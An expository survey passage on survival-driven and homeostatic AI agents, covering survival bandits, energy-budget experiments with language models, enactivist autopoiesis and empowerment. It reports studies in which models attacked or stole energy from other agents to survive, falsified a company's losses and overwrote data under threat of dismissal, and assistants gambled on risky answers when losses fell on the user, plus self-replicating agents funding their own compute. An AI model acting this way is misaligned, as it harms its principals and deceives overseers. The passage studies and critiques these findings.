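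Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that tries both objectives and favours whichever changes the entropy more, compared with random behaviour. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 10 and the agent can lower it to 9 or raise it to 15, the changes are 10% and 50%, so it will tend to maximise surprise. This agent found the goal in the maze consistently, but its choice depends only on how much it can affect its surroundings, not on whether anyone wants the effect. In a tidy warehouse, for example, it could increase the entropy most by scattering the parcels.

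The designer of a SMiRL agent doesn't specify which states it should prefer, but can influence its preferences. Berseth and colleagues put pictures of a box pattern and a checkerboard into the agent's record before a game of Tetris, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. They also point out that leaving something out of the agent's observations changes what surprises it, so a designer could set tasks by choosing what the agent sees. A robot that observed its charge but not the parcels would have no reason to keep the parcels in order.

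Designers can also add the surprise reward to an ordinary reward. Berseth and colleagues found that a humanoid learning to walk learned faster and fell less when they did this. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did the same with an agent for managing energy use, which made energy use steadier in simulations. The best weight for the surprise reward, found by trying different values, was about 0.12.

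### Where the goal comes from

A goal stays the same when it is written as a probability. Suppose a designer gives the robot 3 points for delivering a parcel and 0 for standing idle. The designer can turn these points into a prior by raising e to the power of each score and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. Delivering then has a probability of 95.3% and idling 4.7%, with surprises of 0.05 and 3.05. The difference is still 3, so an agent that minimises expected surprise under this prior prefers delivering to idling exactly as strongly as one that maximises the points. If the designer scored the wrong thing, converting the scores to probabilities won't correct the mistake.

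Active inference adds a value for information to the robot's preferences. An ordinary maximiser that plans several steps ahead would also read the notice about the charger, because knowing where the charger is would help it later. Expected free energy gives information value even if the robot will never use it. This can make up for poor foresight, but it can also lead the robot to read notices irrelevant to its work.

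Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, thinks the theory offers more than this, but only to machines with the right kind of hardware. Free energy is an energy term minus an entropy term, so a system that minimises it keeps its possibilities as varied as its constraints allow. In Kiefer's account, the constraints act as a reward, and the tendency towards variety produces curiosity, growth and the ability to revise one's own goals.

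Kiefer sees some merit in giving ordinary computers homeostatic objectives. A "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, and an objective spread over many local calculations should be slightly harder to tamper with than a single number. But Kiefer thinks an agent in a digital simulation would keep its goals for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Defenders of fixed utility functions consider this an advantage, but Kiefer takes it as a sign that the agent has no real motivation, since living things do alter their own set points, for instance by changing their habits. Kiefer proposes instead hardware whose random physical fluctuations carry out the agent's reasoning, so that the program can't be separated from the machine.

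*On the possibility of deep alignment* is a philosophical essay and doesn't test whether such hardware would produce different behaviour. Its emphasis on variety is also hard to turn into a design. Berseth and colleagues, also inspired by the free energy principle, built agents that make the states they visit less varied. The two ideas may be compatible, because an agent can keep its surroundings orderly and still have many options, but a designer has to choose which kind of variety to measure. Variety alone also doesn't favour one concrete goal over another. Kiefer admits that plankton would count as deeply aligned with human beings on this account, and that agreement about particular values depends on factors such as culture and learning.

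López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, doubt that the theory can identify agents, because pendulums, power grids and candles may fit the same kind of probabilistic description as organisms. They similarly object to defining agency by self-stabilisation, as Ashby's approach does, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all be stable. Kiefer uses a growing fire as a pure example of life in the broad sense, since it keeps itself going once someone has lit it, but López-Díaz and Gershenson consider a definition that includes flames too permissive. They ask whether a system regenerates the constraints that keep it going and, like the enactivists, whether its goals are its own. The homeostat meets neither condition, since it couldn't repair its magnets and Ashby had set the limits on their movement.

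## Acting on a budget that can run out

An agent with a survival objective only has to avoid running out of charge, money or any other resource it needs to keep running. When chance affects how fast that resource drains, the designer has to decide how the agent should compare different probabilities of survival.

### Two ways to count survival

One option is to maximise the probability that the budget stays above zero until some time T. The other is to maximise the number of steps the agent can expect to stay alive, with later steps discounted. If g is the discount factor, this count is

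P(alive at step 1) + g × P(alive at step 2) + g² × P(alive at step 3) + …

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize this sum if its designer gives it 1 point for every step it is still running. Unlike the probability of lasting until T, the sum depends on every date rather than only one.

The difference matters in a version of gambler's ruin, the problem of a player with limited money who keeps betting until it is gone. Suppose a gambler has $3 and must pay $1 at the start of each round to stay in the casino. The only bet is a $3 ticket, sold before the first round, with a 20% chance of winning $100. The gambler can stay for three rounds without buying the ticket, or buy it and either stay for a hundred rounds if it wins or leave at once if it loses.

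| What the gambler maximises | Keep the $3 | Buy the ticket | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being there in round 3 | 100% | 20% | Keep |
| Chance of being there in round 10 | 0% | 20% | Buy |
| Discounted rounds, g = 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.00 | Keep |
| Discounted rounds, g = 0.95 | 2.85 | 3.98 | Buy |

A gambler has $3, enough for three rounds. If the only goal is to still be playing in round 10, even a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning is worth buying, because the money will run out before then anyway. If future rounds are instead discounted by a factor of 0.9, three certain rounds are worth more than a small chance of many rounds, but at 0.95 they are worth less. Whether an agent that wants to survive should buy the ticket therefore depends on the formula the designer uses to value survival and the number put in it.

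Good odds don't remove the risk of ruin. Suppose the casino drops its fee and the gambler bets $1 every round forever, winning 60% of the time. The chance of eventually going broke from a budget of b dollars is (0.4/0.6)^b, which is 67% with $1, 13% with $5 and 1.7% with $10. A long enough losing streak can use up any budget, so the viability kernel is empty, but each extra dollar reduces the chance of ruin by a third.

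### A budget that caps the agent's losses

Most agents with a budget have some other job to do. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps but has to stop if its budget runs out. In machine learning, a bandit problem (named after slot machines) is a repeated choice between actions with uncertain payoffs. In a survival bandit, which Perotto and colleagues first described in 2019, the payoffs also feed a budget:

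new budget = old budget + max(−old budget, reward)

The process ends when the budget reaches zero, and the agent earns nothing more. Because the budget can't go below zero, an agent with 10 units loses only those 10, even if the loss would otherwise have been 100. Shareholders have the same protection, called limited liability, when a company fails.

The main example is an assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If this falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. Each answer leaves the user satisfied (10 points), neutral (1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one that goes into great depth:

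| Answer | What it earns | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The last column uses clipped rewards, which count no loss beyond the budget. The average clipped reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 for the moderate answer and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 for the extreme answer. With one exchange left, the assistant therefore gives the extreme answer, although it is worse on average when losses are counted in full. Losses of 20 and 100 both count as 10, so only their frequency matters. The extreme answer has the higher average clipped reward at any budget below 50.

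Replacing the rewards with a pure survival objective wouldn't fix this, because a survival agent ignores the size of a fatal loss. At a budget of 10, it would ask for more detail, which carries no risk. If it had to choose between the other two answers, it would give the extreme one, because that ends the conversation 5% of the time and the other ends it 10% of the time.

### When the agent turns cautious or reckless

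The assistant behaves differently when it expects a long conversation. The value of an action is its clipped reward now plus whatever the agent can expect to earn afterwards if it survives. If the future were worth the same at every budget above zero, the agent would prefer a safe action to a risky one whenever

(extra chance of surviving) × (value of the future) > (reward given up now)

At a budget of 10, asking for detail scores 8 points less than the extreme answer but raises the chance of surviving by 5 percentage points. It is the better choice only if the future is worth more than 8 / 0.05 = 160 points, or about 23 exchanges at 7 points each.

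But the value of the future depends on the budget. A successful extreme answer brings the budget to 20, while a question brings it only to 11. Catching up takes nine more questions, each earning about 6 points less than a moderate answer, so asking gives up closer to 8 + 54 = 62 points. The future then has to be worth 1,240 points, or roughly 180 exchanges. This rough estimate fits the exact solution that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the assistant stops taking the risky option between horizons of 100 and 200.

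They prove a general version of the rule that accounts for differences between budgets. As the horizon gets longer, they argue, the value of the future grows faster than the advantage of starting with a large budget, since an agent that survives can usually rebuild. An ever smaller improvement in the chance of survival is then enough to make the agent choose the safest action.

Near the end, the future is worth almost nothing, so the agent's choice depends on the clipped rewards. If the budget is also tiny, the agent can lose almost nothing from a bad outcome, so it picks the action that offers the most when only good outcomes count. With one exchange left, the assistant prefers the extreme answer to the moderate one at budgets up to 50, but the theorem that establishes this behavior guarantees it only up to 0.5. An agent with a large enough budget ignores survival and takes the action with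 the highest expected reward. The budget needed for this falls as the end approaches.

The same switch occurs in a simpler game. A player with $1 chooses each round between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal odds. A player who had to cover losses in full would never choose gold, because its average payoff is zero. But a player who can lose only the money in hand should start with gold in a three-round game, because that leads to an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, the player should start with silver, which leads to an average of $11, compared with $10 for gold.

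Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models. All of them chose silver with ten rounds to play. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told they could compute for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, chose silver. The researchers offer this as an illustration without statistical weight. The prompt stated that play would stop when the money ran out, but didn't specify what would happen to an unpaid debt. GPT-4o counted the $10 loss in full, and silver is the right choice under that interpretation.

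### When someone else pays for the loss

An agent usually acts for a person or company, which economists call its principal. The principal may have to pay for any loss beyond the agent's budget. Suppose the coin player is a trading program whose owner owes any money it loses beyond its $1. In the three-round game, the program flips gold first. If it wins, it flips gold again, and it flips silver in the last round only if it has won twice. The owner ends with an average of $1.25. Flipping silver every time would have left the owner with $4.

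The agent and its principal may also care about different lengths of time. An assistant that plans only to the end of one conversation and gambles on its last answer is a bad fit for a user who will come back for months. Conversely, an assistant that plans hundreds of exchanges ahead with a low budget will keep asking for more detail when a moderate answer would serve the user better on average.

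Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive two remedies and work through them in the assistant example, but they don't test either on trained agents. They first rule out the obvious remedy, heavier penalties, because an assistant with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the penalty for a very dissatisfied user is 100 points or 1,000.

The principal can instead increase the reward for harmless outcomes. This provably works whenever some available action shares no possible outcome with the harmful one. For example, asking for detail leaves the user neutral, which the extreme answer never does. Raising the reward for leaving the user neutral from 1 to anything above 9 therefore stops an assistant with a budget of 10 from gambling on the extreme answer in the last exchange. The same bonus would make an assistant with plenty of budget ask needless questions, so the principal should offer it only when the budget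 is low.

If the assistant couldn't ask for detail, a bonus could still rule out a very dissatisfied user, although the paper says none could. Only the moderate answer can leave a user dissatisfied but not very dissatisfied, so any positive bonus for that outcome would make the assistant choose the moderate answer. But the principal would then be rewarding the assistant for leaving users dissatisfied.

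The other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra steps it needs is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe action and the risky one. Ten rounds are enough in the coin game, but the assistant needs more than a hundred exchanges because its options differ by only a few percentage points. Longer plans also take more computing and make the assistant too cautious, so it keeps asking questions. The results imply that a bigger budget would be a simpler fix. With one exchange left and more than 50 units, the assistant gives the moderate answer, as its principal would want.

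All of this assumes an agent that has a single resource, knows the odds of every outcome and plans perfectly.

### Survival written as energy

Karagöz (2025), in *Energentic Intelligence*, makes survival the agent's whole purpose. The proposal is for machines that harvest their own energy, monitor their own temperature and cut back on computing when energy is short or heat builds up. Karagöz contrasts these machines with agents that maximise external rewards, but states their goal through an "Energetic Utility Function":

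utility at time t = expected energy gained at t − expected energy spent at t

The survival horizon is the latest time at which the running total of this utility is still zero or more, and the agent chooses the policy with the longest horizon. The survival agent therefore also maximises a formula that its designer wrote.

The formula doesn't quite measure survival. It leaves out the energy the agent starts with, so a machine with a full battery and no income has no horizon. It also ignores earlier shortages, because it takes the latest time at which the total is positive. A solar-powered machine that ran flat overnight would count as surviving if the next day's sun could have made up the deficit. Finally, the formula relies on averages. The gambler's $3 ticket returns $20 on average, enough to pay for seventeen rounds, but four in five gamblers would be out of the casino before playing the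 first round.

Karagöz compares three controllers in a simulated grid where the supply of energy and the surrounding temperature vary. The first computed at a constant rate and failed by the fifth step. The second only gathered energy, and survived but did no computing. The third, trained by Q-learning, gathered enough energy to compute from time to time without overheating. Karagöz counts the third as the success and writes that the second abandoned its purpose. But the second did persist, so this criticism makes sense only if the machine also has work to do. The third controller's training also still relied on a reward supplied by the designer, in this case a custom one for staying within safe levels of energy and heat.

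### Language models short of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests language models on a grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Each model controls an agent that uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from each energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. The agent can also share energy with other agents, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal, not even survival. As in *BioBlue*, the models only read about their energy and were not rewarded in training for conserving it.

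When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without instructions to do so. Once they had enough, agents running GPT-4.1 mini settled near the food, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring.

To create extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In some trials, they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. In a separate test, they told a single agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the route was safe, and in the other it crossed a poison zone described in the prompt as deadly.

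| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure, safe route | Went for the treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
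| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-sixth, and their standard deviations fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five of them, and in one of six when told it was a game. If the sentence about the game had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

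An attack in this test could only postpone death. An agent that stood still with 20 units would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour would roughly double that. Some agents announced what they were doing, and one sent its victim an apology before attacking. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary prompt and in all trials under the game prompt.

Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its earlier attacks may have come from a genuine survival instinct. But a language model continues the text it receives, and a prompt about starving agents who can "attack and kill" one another may simply lead to a grimmer story than a prompt about a game. They acknowledge that the behaviour could be sophisticated pattern matching. Their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive doesn't fit the table, since GPT-4.1 and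 Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

The treasure test is also hard to interpret. The models that always entered the poison zone advanced about 7 cells north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure might therefore have stayed out too. To separate that motive from a desire to survive, an experimenter could make the poison kill the agent only after it reached the treasure. Then only an agent that valued its own survival would stay out.

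Experiments from 2026 changed the rules of these worlds, and with them the behaviour that scarcity produced. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged five small language models for every token they generated (a token is a short piece of text). The cost was

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)

where size is in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 30 units and a model of size 9 45 units. The models earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering multiple-choice questions, with more for harder ones, and shut down at zero unless another agent donated energy. A model therefore had to judge whether a question was worth the thinking it would take.

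The larger models used more energy than they gained, even when Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting extra energy for model size. In the competitive version of the basic experiment, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds of every run. The prompt told every agent to survive, but also to maximise either its own energy or the group's. Agents working for the group donated energy to revive others, and sometimes shut down as a result. When the experimenters added a way to sabotage others that used little energy, agents rarely used it, though in the competitive version some gave self-serving advice. These agents aren't mortal in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense, because a donation can revive them, so shutting down may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems.

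Agents stole energy from each other in *TerraLingua* (2026), a world in which each agent knows how much energy and lifetime it has left. One agent twice took energy from another, which took some back and called it self-defence. The first then wrote a log of the "mutual energy theft" and withdrew, while the second kept watch for further attacks. *You Only Align Once* (2026) puts 100 language-model agents in a world where they need both sugar and spice to live. Half of them use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly, so they have to trade, and either side can break its promise. In Masumori and Ikegami's test, by contrast, two starving agents have no food and nothing to trade, so each can gain time only at the other's expense.

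An agent may also manage someone else's budget. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) made language models the financial managers of a company and told them they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. The company made a profit in 2020 and 2021 and a loss in each of the next three years. Across five runs each, four models always reported the profits correctly. For 2024, three of them reported a false profit in four of the five runs, and the fourth did so in two. Some also overwrote the original data. The models had to protect the reported profit, which they could change by typing a different number. Comparing good and bad years doesn't isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal, since a model might also falsify a loss to please the board.

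### Whether agents that want to survive behave well

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) tested whether agents built to survive would become less ethical as danger increased. The agents played a text adventure that GPT-4o generated during play. Each scene offered four choices, and another copy of GPT-4o determined which were fatal and scored the ethics of each from 0 (cruelty) to 100 (love). The agents trained on 1,500 scenes, with the danger rising every 500, and were then tested on 300 scenes at all levels of danger.

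Two of the agents were neural networks that learned to predict the chance of surviving each choice and took the safest. One learned through an evolutionary method that varied its structure and weights, and it made more ethical choices as the danger rose. The other used a statistical method to adjust its weights and became less ethical as the danger rose. The third agent was GPT-4o itself, given a written summary of lessons from earlier scenes. It survived best and also chose more ethically as the danger rose.

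Both networks had the survival objective, so it can't explain the contrast between them. The game may account for some of the good behaviour. At medium danger, choices that led to survival averaged 51.5 on ethics and fatal choices averaged 41.7, so an agent could score well on ethics merely by staying alive. At high danger the averages were 50.0 and 49.4, and ethics no longer had a clear connection with survival. GPT-4o also had an advantage as a player, because copies of the same model wrote the scenes and decided who died. Waldner and Miikkulainen call their evidence preliminary and conclude only that optimising for survival may not make an agent ethical.

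### Agents that pay for their own computing

A few developers have put agents on real budgets. *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, a web page from the now-offline service build or die, describes one such service. A customer gave an agent a goal, a starting balance, a computer, an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. Every call to a language model cost the agent money, and the run ended when the balance reached zero. As in the survival bandit, survival was a condition of the work rather than its purpose.

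The launch notice, Product Hunt's *build or die*, reported more than 20 agents and 13 deaths. One agent spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Another built 35 apps to try to survive. The service's page features an agent called "theking", whose customer told it to dominate the leaderboard. By its third day it was selling information through an automated service at one cent a call, and after 26 days it had made 10 partnerships and 49 paid calls with other agents on the site. At one cent each, those calls would total 49 cents. Trade between the agents also moves money between their budgets without adding any. These figures come from the operator, which was promoting the service, and they don't show that any agent covered its costs.

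According to AI Explorer in *Automaton*, Conway Research's Automaton agents are designed to earn cryptocurrency to pay for computing and to copy themselves, under three fixed rules that include doing no harm.

A wallet gives such an agent limited liability. If the agent has $1 left and its next action could earn $10 or cause $1,000 of damage, it can lose only the dollar, while its owner may have to pay for the rest. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' reasoning implies that an agent that maximises its earnings and plans only a few steps ahead has the most reason to take such a gamble when its money has almost run out.

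## Agents that maintain themselves

An AI agent that earns the money for its own computing still depends on people to make its chips and replace its failed disks. A bacterium makes and repairs its own parts. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based a definition of life on this ability, which they called autopoiesis. Some researchers think an artificial agent would need the same ability before anything could be good or bad for it. Other researchers, with more practical aims, hope that machines with something to lose will adapt better and take more care of others.

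### A network that makes its own parts

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) follow Varela's later work in defining an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components continuously regenerate the network and set the system apart from its surroundings as a distinct unit. In a cell, the network is the metabolism. It builds the membrane, which keeps the metabolism's molecules from drifting apart.

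The parts of a watch also depend on one another, since the hands won't turn without the spring. But the spring doesn't make the hands. Someone has to make the parts separately and then put them together.

Varela later complained that people were applying the term autopoiesis too loosely, for example to social institutions. He introduced a broader term, organisational closure, for any network of processes that depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognisable unit. It covers the immune system and the nervous system, and because its definition isn't limited to molecules, it could also cover a machine. Froese and Ziemke say such a system has constitutive autonomy when it keeps itself in existence under precarious conditions, meaning that it would fall apart if it stopped working.

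The philosopher Hans Jonas explained precariousness by comparing organisms with feedback devices. A device exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep going to exist. The charging robot's wheels, motors and program stay intact when its battery runs flat, whereas a bacterium's membrane breaks down and the cell soon disintegrates once its metabolism stops for good. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that engineers have a good reason to avoid building machines that disintegrate when they lose power.

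### Degrees of trouble

Autopoiesis does not come in degrees. Suppose a cell dies if its sugar store falls below 1 unit. One cell's store has been steady at 5 units all day, and another's has dropped from 9 to 5 in the last hour. Both cells are autopoietic, and the definition gives no grounds for saying that the second is in trouble. By that definition, anything that doesn't destroy a cell is fine for it. An event that does destroy the cell can't be bad for it either, because the cell no longer exists.

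Ezequiel Di Paolo added a condition, adaptivity, to account for how conditions can be better or worse for a system. An adaptive system can detect, at least when it is close to one of its limits, whether it is moving towards that limit or away from it, and if towards, it acts to slow down or turn back. The cell with the falling store would have to detect the fall and respond, perhaps by swimming towards richer water. Drifting there by luck would save the cell but wouldn't make it adaptive. A designer can compute a viability kernel and give a robot the resulting rules, but Di Paolo's condition requires the system to do its own monitoring.

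Froese and Ziemke turned constitutive autonomy and adaptivity into design principles for AI. Constitutive autonomy requires a system to generate its own identity at some level of description. They consider both necessary for an agent to have purposes and a meaningful view of its world, but don't claim that they are sufficient together. They wrote mainly for scientists who build artificial systems to understand minds, and they accept that engineers may not need either one.

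Adaptivity is much easier to build than constitutive autonomy. A robot that monitors its battery and returns to its charger before running out already has something like adaptivity. Froese and Ziemke argue that this is not enough, because the robot's limits are set by its designer rather than arising from the robot's own activity of maintaining itself.

### Who decides what counts as failure

If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the room is too cold. If someone then turns the dial to 15, the same room is too warm, though the thermostat itself is in no better or worse condition.

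Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot that must keep moving around on a table without falling off. They counted it as cognitive because it uses what it senses to stay within these limits. Froese and Ziemke responded by adding an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. Crossing the middle would break this rule, but it would matter only to the experimenter.

Nobody can move a cell's limits like this. If its sugar runs too low for its reactions to continue, it can't repair its membrane and it disintegrates, regardless of what limit a biologist has recorded. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the difference in terms of function. A thermostat has its function because a user or designer gave it one, whereas a part of an organism has a function because its activity helps to maintain the whole, which in turn maintains the part. A heart, for example, pumps blood to the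 whole body, including the heart itself.

The charging robot is somewhere in between. It stops at 0, so that limit isn't arbitrary, but its activity never produced its battery or motors. Suppose its designer adds a 3D printer, and the robot spends part of each day printing new wheels, motor parts and parts for the printer. If the printer breaks, the robot can't replace its wheels when they wear out, and without working wheels it can't fetch plastic for the printer. The robot would then have a simple form of organisational closure, though it would still rely on someone else for its plastic and electricity, much as a cell relies on its surroundings for sugar. Froese and Ziemke consider a fully metabolising machine impractical and perhaps impossible.

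### Is breakdown bad for the system?

Enactivists claim more than that a cell has its own standard of failure. Jonas attributed concern to anything that exists by constantly regenerating itself, and held that its minimum concern is to go on existing. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The system continually produces the parts it consists of, and will disintegrate if it stops.
2. Some events help it to continue, and others bring it closer to stopping.
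3. Therefore some events are good for the system and others are bad for it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers often slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Steps 1 and 2 are statements of fact, but step 3 introduces a value. A chemist could describe every reaction in a dying cell without implying that anything had gone wrong. A forest fire also helps create the conditions it needs, by drying out the trees ahead of it, but few people think rain is bad for the fire in a way that should trouble anyone.

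*Living systems* makes a related objection by comparing enactivism with the older autopoietic theory it draws on. According to the paper, autopoietic theory explains life by the same principles as any other natural phenomenon. Both schools start from the two-way relationship between an organism and its surroundings, but the paper argues that this relationship doesn't justify the enactivists' use of the language of purposes.

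The best reply is to make the weaker claim that an event can be bad for something without anyone having a duty to prevent it. Drought is bad for an oak, and rust is bad for a knife, because each makes the thing do worse by some standard. The knife's standard comes from people who want to cut things, while the oak's comes from how the oak maintains itself. The oak's standard also helps explain the oak. Its roots bring in the water that keeps the whole tree alive, including the roots, so what the roots are for is part of the reason they are still there. López-Díaz and Gershenson's requirement that a system regenerate the constraints that sustain it would exclude the forest fire, which burns its fuel without replacing it.

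This reply justifies saying that the oak can malfunction, but it doesn't show that malfunction matters to the oak. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that the step from precarious existence to a meaningful perspective isn't logically necessary, and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the resulting theory. They also draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who started from human experience. Things matter to us, and we perceive other animals as agents too, so it is reasonable to suppose that each animal has a world that matters to it. This inference depends on how closely the animal resembles us. A machine that rebuilt itself would resemble us in the respect enactivists consider crucial but might differ in most others.

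Even in the modest version, a self-maintaining system's standard needn't match that of anyone around it, which is awkward for anyone who wants a useful machine. Chemotherapy is bad for a tumour's cells in the same sense that drought is bad for an oak, but it can save the patient. Similarly, the robot with the printer could do well by its own standard while the parcels piled up. That is a drawback for its owner, but not for enactivists, who object to goals borrowed from a designer.

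### Bodies that can be damaged

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made a less demanding proposal in a 2019 article on homeostasis and soft robotics. Their machines would have to look after vulnerable bodies, but not produce their own parts. This might give the machines something like feelings. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, define vulnerability as a circular relationship in which an agent's internal condition affects its ability to regulate that condition, so an agent in worse condition is less able to maintain itself.

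The charging robot isn't vulnerable in this sense, because it moves as well with 5 units of charge as with 95. Suppose its motors work less efficiently when its battery is low, so that a move uses 3 units instead of 2 whenever the charge is below 20. The robot now needs 16 units instead of 11 to get back from cell 5 with some charge left, and 27 instead of 21 from cell 10. It has to turn back sooner because each delay also increases the charge needed for the journey.

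Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Damasio, list other ways to build vulnerability into a simulation. A camera could lose sharpness as energy runs low, joints could wear out, or damage could alter the program that chooses the agent's actions. Engineers usually protect agents from such effects, but Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this protection also limits how much an agent can change when its surroundings do, and that an agent can't have this flexibility without risking a change for the worse. Animals may be unable to avoid that trade-off, but a robot often can, by saving a copy of its program before trying a drastic change and restoring the copy if the change fails.

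To explain what a vulnerable agent should aim for, Christov-Moore and colleagues use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions could carry about its observations some number of steps later. If nothing happens by chance, the formula is simple:

empowerment = log₂(number of different observations the agent could bring about)

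Take the robot with its original motors, and suppose that it senses only its position and that a stopped robot senses nothing. Its empowerment over ten steps, starting from cell 10, depends on its charge:

| Charge | What it could sense after ten steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Any of 21 positions | 4.4 bits |
| 14 | Any of 7 positions, or nothing | 3 bits |
| 10 | Nothing | 0 bits |

A dead agent has no empowerment, because all its actions lead to the same result. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive, even without a reward for survival. It also has a reason to avoid getting trapped or losing the use of a limb. But it can miss a danger if it calculates empowerment over too few steps. At cell 30 with a charge of 60, the robot again has 4.4 bits of empowerment over ten steps, although it needs 61 units to get back to the charger. The problem shows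 up only in a longer calculation, because after sixty steps the robot will have stopped whatever it does. For this reason, Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents to consider long horizons.

They expect two benefits from this. One is generalisation, the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. An agent that has to keep its options open for a long time in changing surroundings will do better if it learns what causes what than if it memorises which action worked where. That is plausible, but it also applies to agents without vulnerable bodies, such as one that earned points for deliveries in many different buildings over many years.

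The other expected benefit is care for others. If two robots can push each other to the charger, each has more options while the other works, and so has a reason to keep it in repair. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, because it doesn't fully control even its own body. Its model of itself may therefore include other agents that behave reliably and coordinate with it, so that looking after them becomes part of looking after itself.

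The paper limits its claim about cooperation to agents that depend on one another enough. It calls treating empowerment as a contest "frequently maladaptive", which allows that doing so sometimes works. If two robots share one charger and neither can help the other, each would have more options without its rival. The paper opens with eldercare as one of the jobs such agents will do. The patients who most need help, such as those with dementia, may be unable to do anything for a robot and may not behave predictably, so neither route to care gives the robot much reason to help them.

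Christov-Moore and colleagues point to experiments with a similar objective, the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent maximises the variety of its future actions and states. Simulated agents went straight to food when their energy was low and otherwise roamed. In a version with a pet, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more, though it had no instruction to help. It did this when its description of the world included the pet's states, so whoever chooses what that description includes strongly influences whom the agent helps.

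### When agents feed each other

Yoshida and Man tested more directly what makes a homeostatic agent help another. They based their first simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbour that had none. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. A run ends when either agent's energy has stayed low for ten steps, or after 2,000 steps in total. A Partner that never received food would last about twenty steps on average.

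The Possessor learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward proportional to the fall in its drive. The experimenters varied whether it could observe the Partner's energy and whether the Partner's deficit counted towards its own drive. When the deficit did count, the formula was

drive = Possessor's drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

They trained agents twenty times in each condition:

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's deficit counts | What the Possessor learned |
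|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food; runs stayed short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not; long runs |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was low; long runs |

Knowing that the Partner was hungry made no difference unless the Partner's hunger also affected the Possessor's reward. If low energy counts as a drive of 1, the Possessor earns 1 point for eating when its own energy is low. It earns 0.5 points for feeding a hungry Partner if its reward includes the Partner's hunger, and nothing otherwise.

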